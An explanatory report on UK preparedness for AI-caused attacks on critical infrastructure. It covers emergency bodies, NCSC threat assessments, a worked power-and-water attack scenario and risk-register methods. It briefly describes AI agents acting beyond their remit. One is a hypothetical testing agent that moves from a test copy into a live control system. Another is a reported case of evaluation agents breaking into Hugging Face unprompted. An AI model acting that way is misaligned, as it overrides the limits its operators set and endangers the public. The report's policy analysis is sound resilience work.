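# How prepared the UK and similar states are for AI-caused attacks on critical infrastructure

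## AI-caused emergencies and the bodies that respond to them

An AI-caused emergency is a sudden event that threatens serious harm to the public and has an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a main cause, whether people misused the system or it acted without instruction. The harm may be familiar. A power cut leaves a town dark and cold whether a storm brought down the lines or software opened the switches, and the British state has long had arrangements for responding to power cuts. Whether those arrangements would cope if AI were the cause is a newer question, which became widely debated in the UK in September 2025.

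Much of what people fear from AI would not happen suddenly. British officials divide national risks into acute ones, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, and chronic ones, which wear down the economy or national security over years. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a companion to the public list of the country's most serious risks, gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change. But a chronic risk can lead to an acute one, as a warming climate leads to floods, and the government requires anyone assessing an acute risk to show how AI might contribute to it.

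The phrase "a main cause" is harder to apply. If a criminal uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email and then breaks into a water company's systems by hand, AI has played only a minor part. AI is clearly a main cause if AI agents (models given a goal and the freedom to pursue it step by step) find the way in and choose each move. Many real attacks will fall between these two cases, and investigators may need weeks to work out how much AI contributed.

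### Misuse, uninstructed action and failure

AI could cause an emergency if people use it to carry out attacks. On 26 November 2026, staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, detected an intrusion and began taking services offline. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government had not named the tools or methods, and that its assessment was not a completed forensic finding. The department still paid pensions and benefits as normal, so the attack did not reach the scale of an emergency.

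An AI system may also act without instruction. Suppose an electricity company sets an agent to probe a copy of its control system for weaknesses, and the agent finds a route into the live system and continues there. There is no attacker to identify or deter, and the company's staff may be slow to believe what they are seeing. Specialists call the severe form of this "loss of control". In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms the government had for coordinating preparedness for such a case across departments. In the reply, published by Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan described research into the problem and a fund of up to £27 million for more of it, but named no coordination mechanism. The government may have mechanisms he did not mention, although the question asked for them directly.

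An AI system that a service depends on may also simply fail. A group of hospitals might rely on one AI service to read its scans, for example, and lose it because of a faulty update. The nearest real event is the global IT outage of July 2024, which led the UK government to add "digital resilience failure" to its register of risks. A country's exposure to such failures depends on how much it hands over to AI. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) urged the government to set red lines barring operators from using autonomous agents in functions such as power supply.

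These distinctions affect who needs to respond. Police and intelligence officers can pursue an attacker, but a runaway agent has to be dealt with by whoever can shut it down, and a failed system needs engineers and an older way of doing the job. Control room staff may not be able to tell these cases apart in the first hour.

### Critical national infrastructure and who owns it

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) means the facilities, systems and networks whose loss would badly damage essential services or national security. According to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, the official definition also covers assets whose loss would have significant economic or social effects. The UK government has designated 13 CNI sectors, including energy, water, transport and defence.

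Harm can spread beyond the sector where an attack or accident occurs. In June 2024 an attack on a supplier to the National Health Service forced hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde electricity substation closed Heathrow airport. Officials are building an interactive map of all the country's critical national infrastructure, largely to find such dependencies before an accident or attack exposes them.

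Private companies own much of this infrastructure, including the electricity distribution networks and, in England, the water supply, though most hospitals are public. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025), which sets the government's strategy for emergencies, acknowledges that a company may follow its own commercial interests within the limits of regulation, even though the public depends wholly on its services. In an emergency, the government cannot run an electricity network itself and has to work through the people who do.

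AI adds another set of infrastructure owners, many of them abroad. According to POST, large US technology companies hold about two thirds of the European cloud market. The UK hosts more than 520 data centres, which are now classed as critical national infrastructure themselves.

### From the control room to COBR

British emergency planning follows the principle of subsidiarity, which means that people make decisions at the lowest level that can handle them. Most incidents never involve central government. The first responder in an infrastructure emergency is therefore the essential-service operator, the company or public body that runs the service. Its engineers know the equipment and are usually the only people who can get it working again.

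The police, fire and ambulance services, councils and health bodies in the operator's area plan together through a local resilience forum. England has 38 forums and Wales has four, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own equivalents. A forum is a planning partnership with no emergency equipment of its own, so its members carry out the response.

The sector's regulator (Ofgem, for electricity and gas) enforces the operator's obligations. The operator gets technical help with a cyber attack from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC advises and investigates, while the operator keeps running the network. The NCSC grades incidents by severity, with "national cyber emergency" at the top. In its 2025 annual review it counted 429 incidents, of which 204 were in the top three grades, which it calls nationally significant.

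In the UK government, each serious risk has a lead department, which must plan for it and manage it if it happens. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads on power failures. If an emergency is too large for one department, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, with support from the Cabinet Office. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a one-year progress report from the Cabinet Office, describes a COBR Directorate, formed in 2025 by merging the unit that managed crises with the one that planned for them.

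The government's published outline for a national power outage illustrates how government bodies would work together. The energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator, which balances the electricity system, to restore power. Every other department would look after its own sector, with health officials responsible for hospitals and education officials for schools. The Cabinet Office would coordinate the work, keep ministers informed and send an alert to mobile phones telling people to listen to Radio 2 or Radio 4.

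COBR gets regular practice at responding to emergencies. The Cabinet Office's examples from the year to July 2026 include heatwaves, winter storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. None is a cyber attack, although the security minister's foreword to the same document mentions several major ones that year. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that the committee's recent experience is mostly with other kinds of emergency.

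This chain is a simplification, because in a fast-moving attack the operator, the NCSC and the Cabinet Office would probably all be speaking to each other within the same hour. Who should lead is debatable when the cause falls outside any one department's remit.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, knows more about advanced models than any other part of government. It describes itself as "a research organisation" on the page where it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its staff test models and study their risks, but it is not an emergency service or a regulator. In April 2026, they judged that a preview of Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, could attack small and weakly defended business systems without human help, and ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders as a result.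 AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

AISI lacks authority over companies. When Burnham set out his AI policy in November 2026, he asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the institute is now closer to the centre of the government's crisis response than it used to be. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that in July 2026 the prime minister broke up the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

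### Preventing, preparing and responding

Preventing an incident means stopping it from happening. For example, a developer trains its model to refuse to help with attacks, or an operator fixes a software weakness before anyone finds it. Prevention will sometimes fail, so preparing means writing and rehearsing plans, storing spare equipment and agreeing in advance who can give which orders. Responding begins once the incident has happened, and includes cutting off the attacker, moving patients, bringing in water and restoring the supply.

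A measure can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, a legal power to order the shutdown of an AI system is preparation when Parliament passes it and response when a minister uses it. One reason to legislate before a crisis is speed. Researchers at Chatham House, the international affairs institute, think that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis and that governments with ready-made options could act faster. They acknowledge that using those options would still depend on political will at the time.

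The British debate has mostly been about preparation. In late September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a report arguing that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that officials would scramble for levers and "might be pulling them and finding that they're not really attached to anything." He assumed that dangerous models would be in wider use than anyone would ideally want, and asked what a government should do in that case.

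This was politically attractive because a government that wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington could prepare for disasters without telling companies which models they were allowed to build. It would still be regulation, because the Centre wanted developers to report serious incidents and ministers to have emergency powers over developers, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary of the report for the law firm Burges Salmon.

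The government had already conceded something close to the Centre's claim about its powers. Two months earlier, in the Resilience Action Plan, it wrote that it had "few legislative means" of intervening quickly, without a company's consent, when that company's behaviour might cause an emergency. This supports the Centre's case but does not settle it, because the passage concerns companies in general and makes an exception for heavily regulated sectors such as energy. Narayan's position in March 2026 was that the government would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps.

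### The worked scenario

An invented case helps show what each body could do. At 06:00 on a Monday, AI agents attack three electricity distributors (the companies that carry power from the national grid to homes) and a water company. About 400,000 homes have no power by 09:00. Nobody in government yet knows who, if anyone, launched the agents.

The target is realistic. The UK Government's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* notes that in December 2025 attackers tried to disrupt energy systems in Poland through distributed energy resources, the small generators and batteries connected across a modern network. The emergency is deliberately moderate in size. With 400,000 homes without power, it is well short of the national outage covered by the Cabinet Office's outline, but it involves several companies and two sectors from the start. Water companies also need electricity for their pumps,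 so the two halves of the attack make each other worse.

The kind of software behind an attack hardly matters to the households affected. They need heat, water, information and, in some cases, a working medical device, and local responders do much the same job as after a storm. But how to stop the attack often depends on where the AI model is running.

In variant (a), the AI runs on a US developer's servers. The developer could cut off the accounts behind the attack if it can identify them. British ministers can reach such companies, and on 28 November 2026 Burnham spoke to the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the servers are in another country and subject to its laws, so ministers who phone the developer can only ask it to act.

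In variant (b), the model runs in a UK data centre, where British law applies and officials could physically reach the site. But the Labour MP Alex Sobel told the Commons that the UK has no sovereign capability to "pull the plug" on a data centre in an AI emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He was arguing for his amendment to create last-resort powers. Computer Weekly reported that the amendment would also require data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. A shutdown could itself harm people, because UK data centres hold data for other critical services, and the same site might hold a hospital's records.

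In variant (c) the model is open-weight, meaning that its files are public and anyone can run a copy. The copies are on scattered machines that nobody has yet located. No company can withdraw the model, and ministers have no single building to close. Defenders have to work inside the networks of the distributors and the water company, shutting the agents out of one system after another while new copies try again.

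## How AI changes attacks on infrastructure

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of how attackers will use AI up to 2028. Its most widely reported judgement concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware will hit the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90% on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts share and the NCSC uses for all its judgements.

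Other versions of the judgement are looser. An industry summary, techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, uses "likely", which means 55 to 75% on the same scale. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, gives no probability and describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years.

The NCSC's judgement would be correct if criminals used AI-powered malware to lock a single hospital's booking system in 2027, even if no patient came to harm. The NCSC is not forecasting that AI will black out a city or attack without instruction. It also considers it "highly likely" that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure.

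The NCSC also thinks AI mostly helps attackers do what they already do. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, says AI is "unlikely" to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them work on a larger scale. Evidence from real incidents so far supports this view. The trade association techUK notes in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that the NCSC had not seen attackers use AI to carry out any new class of attack.

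This may sound reassuring, but a familiar method can still produce an unfamiliar emergency if it works faster or in many places at once.

### Less time to fix a flaw

When someone finds a flaw in software, the maker normally writes a fix and announces it, and each customer then has to install it. The announcement also tells attackers where to look, so customers need to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had already fallen to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further. According to *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (The IT Nerd, 2026), the 2026 review raises a more worrying possibility, that attackers could use AI to find flaws and exploit them before organisations have installed the fixes. If attackers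 find a flaw that nobody else knows about, the maker will not yet have written a fix for customers to install.

Infrastructure companies are badly placed for this. An office can update its laptops overnight, but a water company may have to test a fix on spare equipment and then wait for a planned shutdown, because a faulty update could stop the pumps. Some of the equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes. In June 2026 Horne called it highly likely that attackers would use AI against known flaws in such ageing technology by 2028, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*.

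AI can find flaws for defenders too. The NCSC's Project DROMOS used frontier models to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of possible problems, but somebody still has to check and repair each one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts to UK organisations in autumn 2026, after researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The NCSC can send such warnings in seconds, but it can't supply the engineers to act on them.

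The shorter interval means that responders will get no useful warning before many emergencies. Operators who do get a warning will face a difficult choice. An electricity distributor that hears of a flaw on Sunday night, with no fix available, can leave its remote controls connected and risk an attack, or disconnect them and send staff to operate substations by hand. If it disconnects them, staff will have to travel to faults that a controller could have cleared remotely.

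### More targets at once

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, just under one a day, and classed 80 as nationally significant. In the worked scenario, four infrastructure companies ask for help within the same hour.

Emergency services and utilities cope with surges in demand by borrowing staff and equipment. After a storm, electricity distributors lend each other engineers and generators. They can do this because a gale that brings down lines in Cumbria usually does no damage in Kent. A cyber attack need not be confined to one region, because many operators buy the same equipment from the same few suppliers, and a flaw in one product can expose companies across the country. Even a distributor that has not been attacked might not lend its engineers, in case it is next.

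The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 came close to this pattern. In cold weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, all on the same day. Operators lost contact with some of the farms, but the farms kept generating, and nobody lost electricity or heat. CERT Polska, the Polish counterpart of the NCSC's incident team, suspected that a language model had written part of the destructive software found at the manufacturer. That would be a minor role for AI, and nothing in the public findings suggests that AI chose the targets or directed the attack. The attackers hit more than 30 sites in a day largely without AI, which is a reason to take simultaneous attacks seriously regardless of how much AI adds to the threat.

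In October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration controls in French supermarkets, so that some units rose above 50°C and shops had to throw food away, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. A second wave followed in several countries in November. The trade website ITPro counted more than 40 affected stores in seven countries and reported expert warnings that thousands of similar systems remained exposed. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. The NCSC cited the attacks as a warning about the security of connected equipment. They are a good warning because supermarket freezers had not generally been seen as something to defend against foreign attackers. A single freezer matters little, but if enough of them failed together, they would cause a food supply problem.

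AI would make it cheaper to extend this kind of attack to more sites. A human team has to study each new site and gets tired, whereas software agents can work on hundreds of sites in parallel. The number of sites is limited mainly by computing costs and by how similar the sites are. It is uncertain how far this would apply to the specialised machinery of a power network, because no one has yet publicly recorded an attack of that kind.

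### Less skill needed

Disrupting an electricity network has traditionally required expertise in both computer intrusion and electrical engineering, and few groups outside governments have had both. The NCSC's 2025 assessment judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of state and non-state groups to break into systems. Russian attackers have been adapting and retraining open models instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, and criminal gangs can download the same models.

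So far, recorded attacks have come more from skilled attackers than from new ones. In a speech hosted by the defence think tank RUSI in June 2026, Horne attributed about three quarters of the cyber attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. AISI judged that a frontier model could attack small, weakly defended systems unaided, but an electricity control room should be larger and better defended. It seems reasonable to expect that AI will help many more people break into an infrastructure company's office computers, but rather fewer reach its control systems.

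Attackers may be able to disrupt an essential service by disabling only its office computers. A hospital that cannot read its records has to turn patients away even if every machine on the wards is working.

Unskilled attackers are also harder to predict. A hostile state that has broken into a power network may wait for years, saving its access for a war, because it fears retaliation and can use a surprise only once. A teenager or a small gang has less reason to wait. They may also not understand the system they have broken into, and so do more damage than they intended or be unable to undo it when the victim pays the ransom. Responders could therefore be wrong to assume that the attacker has a plan or can stop the attack.

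### Who or what is attacking

Investigators identify attackers partly by the tools they reuse, the language mistakes they make and the hours they work. AI can weaken these clues because a model can write new code for each target, produce faultless English and run at any hour. If Russian intelligence and a criminal gang both use a version of the same open-weight model, investigators who find traces of that model learn little about who is behind an attack.

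Attacks were already hard to attribute before AI. After the Polish attack, CERT Polska and the security company ESET had weeks to study the evidence. CERT Polska connected the attackers' infrastructure with one Russian-linked group, while ESET thought a different Russian-linked group was responsible. In the DWP case, the British government could say after four days only that AI tools appeared to have enabled the intrusion.

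AI agents may also carry out attacks that no person intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. The British government has since committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor and respond to out-of-control AI agents.

An engineer can do most of the work of reconnecting a substation without knowing who disconnected it, but decisions in COBR depend on who was responsible. If it was a state, ministers have to think about allies, retaliation and whether a second attack is coming. If it was a gang, there may be a ransom demand, and the police will want to preserve evidence that the engineers would like to wipe. If it was a runaway AI agent, the most urgent call may be to the company that runs the model. At 09:00 in the worked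 scenario, officials would have to prepare for all three possibilities at once. They would also have to decide what to tell the public, knowing that a false accusation against a foreign government would be difficult to take back.

### How a power cut spreads

Much of the harm in a long power cut comes from other services failing as a result. In Lancaster in December 2015, floodwater put a substation out of action and about 61,000 homes lost power. In a report for the Royal Academy of Engineering, Roger Kemp, an engineer at Lancaster University, wrote that most people soon had no mobile signal or internet, shops could not take card payments, and many residents could not find out what was going on. The outage was accidental, and the rest of the country was working normally and could send help.

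In the worked scenario, the failures would probably arrive in roughly this order.

Communications fail first. Home broadband stops as soon as the router loses power. Most landlines now run over broadband, so they stop too unless the household has a battery. Phone companies have to offer a backup to customers who depend on their landline, but it only has to last an hour. Many mobile masts have little or no backup power, and those that stay on have to carry everybody's calls. By mid-morning some people in the affected areas cannot reach 999, and the government's alert to mobile phones does not reach everyone it is meant for.

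Water usually takes longer to fail, although the upper floors of tall blocks of flats lose it almost immediately because they rely on electric pumps. Elsewhere it keeps flowing for some hours, often from reservoirs on high ground, which drain by gravity but need power to refill. Large treatment works usually have generators, but in this case the water company is also under attack, so its staff may not trust the readings on their screens and may choose to check tanks and valves in person. Sewage pumps also need electricity, and if they stop for long enough, sewage overflows into rivers or streets.

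Traffic lights go out and junctions clog. Petrol stations have fuel but no power to pump it. Some electric trains can continue because railways have their own grid connections, but stations and level crossings may not be able to operate safely. Care workers start missing appointments with people they visit at home, some of whom rely on electrically powered breathing equipment.

The food supply is the slowest to fail, but shops have to close well before they run out of food. Tills and card machines stop first. Chilled food then warms up and the shop has to discard it, though a full freezer may last about a day with its door shut. Deliveries depend on warehouses that need power and on drivers who need fuel and clear roads. A neighbourhood can do without its supermarket for a day if the next town's is open, but it is much worse off if the attackers have disabled the refrigeration there too.

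These failures also hinder the repair itself. Engineers restoring the network need phones to speak to the control room, diesel for their vans and passable roads. A hospital's generator runs only as long as tankers can deliver fuel. Dialysis wards use large amounts of clean water, so a hospital with a working generator may still have to move patients if the water supply fails. As a power cut goes on, more of the services needed to end it stop working, so the second day can be far harder than the first.

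A storm can set off the same sequence, but an attacker can choose where it begins and can hit a service together with its backup. An attacker who still has access can also switch the power off again after engineers have restored it.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

Many security professionals think talk of AI distracts from older, well-known weaknesses. In the NCSC's review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of real accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC tells companies that existing tools and standards work against AI-powered attacks as well as conventional ones. Horne complains that British organisations have been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

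In 2022 criminals stole the personal data of 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer, and published some of their medical details. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and there is no sign that AI played any part. Australia's privacy regulator later alleged in court that the thieves got in with a stolen password because Medibank did not require a second proof of identity from people logging in remotely. If that is right, a cheap and standard precaution would probably have prevented one of the most damaging data breaches in the country's history. The breach hurt the people whose records were published, but it did not stop anyone's treatment.

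A fall in serious incidents, which has had less attention, also supports the sceptics. The NCSC classed 204 incidents as nationally significant in its 2025 review and 80 in its 2026 review, although AI models became far more capable in between. The fall may partly reflect luck or a change in how staff grade incidents, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was already overwhelming the country's defences by the summer. However, the count stops at the end of August, before the supermarket attacks and the intrusion at the DWP, and in November Horne warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

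As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI-caused infrastructure catastrophe in any country. The largest recent power failure in Europe, which blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025, began with a loss of voltage control, and investigators found no sign of a cyber attack. An emergency planner with a limited budget could reasonably spend most of it preparing for floods, storms and faulty equipment.

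The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because the most capable models are only months old and the states best able to cause a catastrophe have strong reasons to hold back in peacetime. Those reasons could disappear in a war, and they do not apply to an AI system acting without instruction. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio suggested to ITPro that smaller attacks may be useful to an adversary as reconnaissance, since they reveal where systems are weak and how operators respond.

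Even if ordinary security would stop most attacks, the number that succeed could still rise sharply. Suppose good practice blocks 99 in every 100 attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, ten succeed. If AI makes attacks so much easier that there are 20,000 attempts, 200 succeed, and defenders would have to block 99.95% to get back to ten. These figures are invented, and real defences do not have a fixed success rate, but the example shows why blocking most attacks may not be enough when a single success can cut off a water supply.

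Many operators have still not adopted the precautions that sceptics rightly say would stop most of these attacks, although operators have known about them for twenty years. Some cannot adopt them quickly, because their equipment predates the internet and replacing it means rebuilding part of a power station or a treatment works. techUK interprets the review as saying that finding and repairing flaws by hand cannot keep up with machines that discover them, and that organisations with old technology and small budgets will fall further behind. Better security would reduce the number of emergencies more cheaply than any plan for handling them, but until the weakest operators have it, the government has to plan for several of them failing at once.

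## Risk assessment, plans and exercises

The British government keeps a list of serious events and plans for those, because it cannot write a separate plan for every way the power might fail. The public version, the National Risk Register, has 95 entries. Each entry has a lead department, which must estimate how likely and how harmful the event would be and then prepare for it. No department has to do this for an event that is not on the list, although plans for other events may still help.

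### How officials score a risk

The lead department starts by describing a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event once officials have left out highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses services such as electricity and telecommunications for longer. Planners who prepared only for a typical flood would run short of boats and beds in a bad one, but they cannot prepare for everything imaginable, so officials must decide which extremes to leave out, which is difficult.

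Officials then give the scenario two scores from 1 to 5. The likelihood score reflects the chance of the event happening within a set period, in bands of below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%. The impact score runs from "minor" to "catastrophic". It covers seven kinds of harm, including those to people, essential services and the economy, and depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, review the work.

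The set period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts because, the UK Government explains in its guide to the register, malicious threats can change much more quickly. A cyber attack and a flood can therefore have the same likelihood score even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year. For example, a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, but over five years it is about 1% a year.

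Careful scoring is little use if officials have chosen the wrong scenario. Before 2020, British officials ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, but they had influenza in mind. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, told a debate that his committee had heard a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By the time of the debate, about 211,000 had died. He said a senior official had also told the committee that governments across the world regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. The Cabinet Office says it has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

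A single AI scenario could mislead planners in the same way. If officials prepared only for variant (a) of the worked scenario, in which the model runs on a US developer's servers, they might assume that the developer could always end the attack by closing some accounts. They would then be unprepared for an attack that used open-weight copies.

### From an entry to a plan

*Cyber attack*, an entry in the 2023 edition of the Cabinet Office's risk register, describes a worst case in which an attack brings down the whole National Electricity Transmission System, the high-voltage network that carries power across Great Britain. Everyone without a backup generator would lose power at once and without warning. Great Britain has never had a nationwide power cut, and officials considered one unlikely.

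The 2026 register's chart of risks does not rate a cyber attack on electricity separately. It combines cyber attacks on many different targets into one rating, as The Record pointed out about the 2023 edition, with a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a "moderate" impact. This makes the ratings seem inconsistent, because the attack in the electricity entry ends in a national power outage, which the chart rates separately as having a low likelihood and a "catastrophic" impact. A reader outside government therefore cannot tell how likely officials think an attack on electricity is.

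Officials next use the scenario to list what the country would need. According to the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, a companion entry that covers failure from any cause, the failure would spread to the other utilities and people would die. Officials draw up planning assumptions from the worst cases and assess 23 national "response capabilities" against them. In 2026 they set up the first dedicated team to challenge that assessment. The assessment is internal, so the public does not know which capabilities are weak.

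Each local resilience forum also writes a community risk register for its own area. Since September 2024, officials have been assessing how ready the forums are for particular problems, including cyber attacks and the loss of telephones, water, gas or electricity. The Cabinet Office says this has helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

Plans for a national blackout ought to provide more than enough generators and rest centres for the 400,000 homes in the worked scenario. But in that scenario most of the country still has electricity, and somebody has to decide whether the distributors that have not been hit should disconnect their remote controls as a precaution. A plan for the largest possible emergency may not help with that decision, because it does not arise when the whole country has lost power.

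### AI in the 2026 register

The current edition of the National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026. The accompanying Cabinet Office press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, puts the number of new risks at seven, but the release and the government's guide name eight between them. Three are cyber attacks, on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems. The guide also lists non-malicious disruption to data infrastructure and "digital resilience failure", the category for mass IT outages. The others are interference in the democratic process, serious disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the national gas network. Officials removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less.

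Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Officials have also raised the impact score for a water supply failure to "catastrophic", after further analysis showed that it would damage other essential services much more than they had thought. It now sits beside a pandemic on the register's chart, with a likelihood of 5 to 25%, so the water company in the worked scenario matters more to official planning than it would have a year earlier.

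AI has no separate entry among the acute risks. The guide mentions it as an aid to cyber attackers. The UK government otherwise treats AI as a chronic risk and assesses it by a different method in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all its risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament. None of the risks added five months later concerns an AI system acting without instruction. No public entry therefore seems to cover such a scenario, though the classified version might.

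The government can reasonably argue that it prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause, and that a separate entry for every cause would make the register unmanageable. But the register already separates some risks by cause. It has one entry for a conventional attack on infrastructure and others for cyber attacks, even though both can cause power cuts, presumably because responders would have to do different things. A runaway AI agent would also need a different response, since a software company in California may be best able to stop it. Listing this as an acute risk would oblige a named department to work out in advance who would contact the company.

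It is less clear how well the register covers several sectors failing at once. It includes a power outage, which would disrupt the many other services that depend on electricity, and an armed attack on the UK mainland, which could damage many sectors directly. In both cases, a single obvious event causes the other failures. The government's guide describes no peacetime case in which separate attacks disable electricity and water at the same time, but it advises infrastructure companies to consider how their emergency plans would work if both failed at once.

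### Whether plans treat risks one at a time

In December 2021 Lord Arbuthnot's committee urged the government to build more general readiness instead of trying to forecast and reduce separate risks, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. Ministers accepted some of this. In December 2022 their Resilience Framework set out aims for a refreshed national risk assessment, including considering multiple scenarios and the links between risks.

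Five years after that report, another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, made much the same complaint. *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, calls existing plans "largely out of date" because they deal with a power cut, a water failure or a cyber attack, but not with several emergencies that coincide or set each other off. The committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, told The National that a cyber attack could quickly lead to a power cut, then a transport shutdown and then empty shelves.

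A register that scores each risk separately can make a combination of risks look negligible when it is almost as likely as either of its parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack that blacks out a region has a 5% chance of happening within two years, and so does an attack that cuts off its water. If the two are independent, the chance of both happening in that period is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, which is in the second-lowest likelihood band. The chance of both happening in the same week is far smaller, and planners could sensibly ignore it. But if the same attackers would use the same flaw against both the power and water companies, the chance of a double attack could be close to 5%, and both attacks would happen on the same day.

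Losing power and water together also strains supplies. The government's guide warns that the usual response to a water failure, tankers and bottled water, could be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers were affected. If the power is off too, the tankers may run short of diesel. A plan for either emergency might look adequate to the department that wrote it, even though it depends on drivers, fuel or soldiers that the other plan also needs.

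In response to the 2026 report, the Cabinet Office said it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to a large home defence exercise planned for 2027 and more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security, according to London Loves Business' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*. Governments normally take about two months to reply formally to a Lords committee.

The committee's criticism is fair, but the government has begun to address the problem. Officials are reviewing the method behind the national assessment, partly so that it can consider more than one scenario for each risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027. They have built a digital tool that helps planners see the effects of several risks occurring together, whose first users were due to start in July 2026. The government has also promised independent panels to scrutinise its plans for "whole-system" emergencies,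 which affect nearly everything at once, and ran a pilot in December 2025. All of this work is recent, however, and the government was already aiming to use multiple scenarios in 2022.

The peers also want a law requiring companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests, exercises that push an organisation until something fails. *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) lists food, energy, water and pharmaceuticals among the sectors the law would cover. A legal duty would help because a company gains little by revealing its own weaknesses, and a failure mainly harms other people. But small suppliers might struggle to pay for the tests, and a company that has to pass one every year may learn to design an easy one.

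The value of stress tests would depend largely on whether organisations had to test together. In the worked scenario, all three electricity distributors might pass separate tests because each assumed it could borrow engineers from the other two. The committee seems to have seen this problem, because it recommends regular stress testing across sectors in the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

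### What past exercises found

Governments rehearse emergencies in two main ways. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their decisions as the organisers feed them news. In a live exercise, they carry the decisions out, which costs more but also tests whether equipment such as backup generators works.

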